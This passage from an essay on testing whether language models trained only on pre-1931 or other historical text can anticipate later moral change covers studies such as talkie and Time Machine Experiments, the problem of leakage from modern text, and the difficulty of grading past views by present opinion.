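Qiu and colleagues also report that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text. *ProgressGym* scores systems on how close they come to later values, whatever those values were, to avoid assuming a direction for moral progress. A change for the worse would therefore count as progress. Steps of a century are also too coarse for the sterilization case, because most of the rise and fall of eugenics took place within a single step.

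Newer projects train models from scratch on old text. This seems necessary, since *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning a modern model reliably reproduces a period's writing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a Polish model limited to text from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, a period that covers the height of eugenics. The largest such model may be talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

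So far researchers have mostly tested these models' knowledge. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events were to talkie, and found that surprise rose for events after 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar pattern for TypewriterLM, another model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained without any text about digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. The models could write only very simple programs.

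Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, did ask talkie for moral verdicts, but to learn about people living today. They had 240 people predict how either talkie or a modern model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. Beforehand, participants on average thought morality had declined over the past century. The perceived decline shrank from 0.80 points on a seven-point scale to roughly zero among those who talked to talkie, and barely changed in the other group. Yakura and colleagues warn that talkie's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that written records are a biased sample of the past, and that there is no easy way to check whether a model describes a period accurately or caricatures it.

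None of these projects tested whether a signal could pick out the moral claims that people later accepted. A rough test is now possible. Bentham's essay wasn't in print before 1931, so it should not be in talkie's training data. Researchers could give talkie the essay along with the best replies, do the same with the arguments for and against sterilization, and see which side its answers shift toward. They could also compare English and Polish models with the classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), whose sources had much less in common with theirs.

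Leaks from later text would make the results hard to interpret. Despite the researchers' filters, talkie has learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train its conversational skills. A mention of the United Nations is plainly a leak, but an objection to compulsory sterilization could come from Claude or from G. K. Chesterton, who published a book against eugenics in 1922.

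### Grading the past by present opinion

A back-test counts a claim as correct because people now accept it, so it seems to assume that present opinion is right, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for moral insights. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it would be suspicious if ours were the first society without massive moral errors. The essay quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who challenges readers to name a past society that avoided oppression, needless war and torture.

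Opinion doesn't always move in one direction either. In *token and taboo*, an online author asked five models to name present-day taboos that might deserve questioning, and judged that the models often found real ones. A commenter pointed out that some of these taboos may have been weaker 300 years ago. If so, someone scoring the models by the opinion of 1726 would have gotten different results.

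The best reply is that a back-test needs present opinion to be right only about the cases it uses. Testers can choose cases where there is a reason to prefer the present verdict besides its being current. Defenders of the law against sex between men, which Bentham attacked, relied partly on false beliefs about weakness and population, and defenders of sterilization laws relied on false beliefs about heredity. In both cases, opinion also changed after the people the laws had harmed could speak more freely. These are reasons to prefer the present verdicts, though they won't convince someone who condemns sex between men on religious grounds alone.

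The test can also work when the answer key contains some mistakes. Suppose present opinion is right in 80% of the chosen cases, half of the claims are correct, and a signal favors 60% of correct claims and 20% of incorrect ones. The signal will then favor 52% of the claims that people now accept and 28% of those they reject. The measured ratio is about 1.9 instead of 3, so the test understates how good the signal is.

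That calculation assumes that the signal's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in present opinion. A signal that merely repeated present opinion would get a perfect score while being wrong about one claim in five. A modern AI system could repeat present opinion without anyone intending it, because its training data includes what people now think of Bentham's view and of eugenics.
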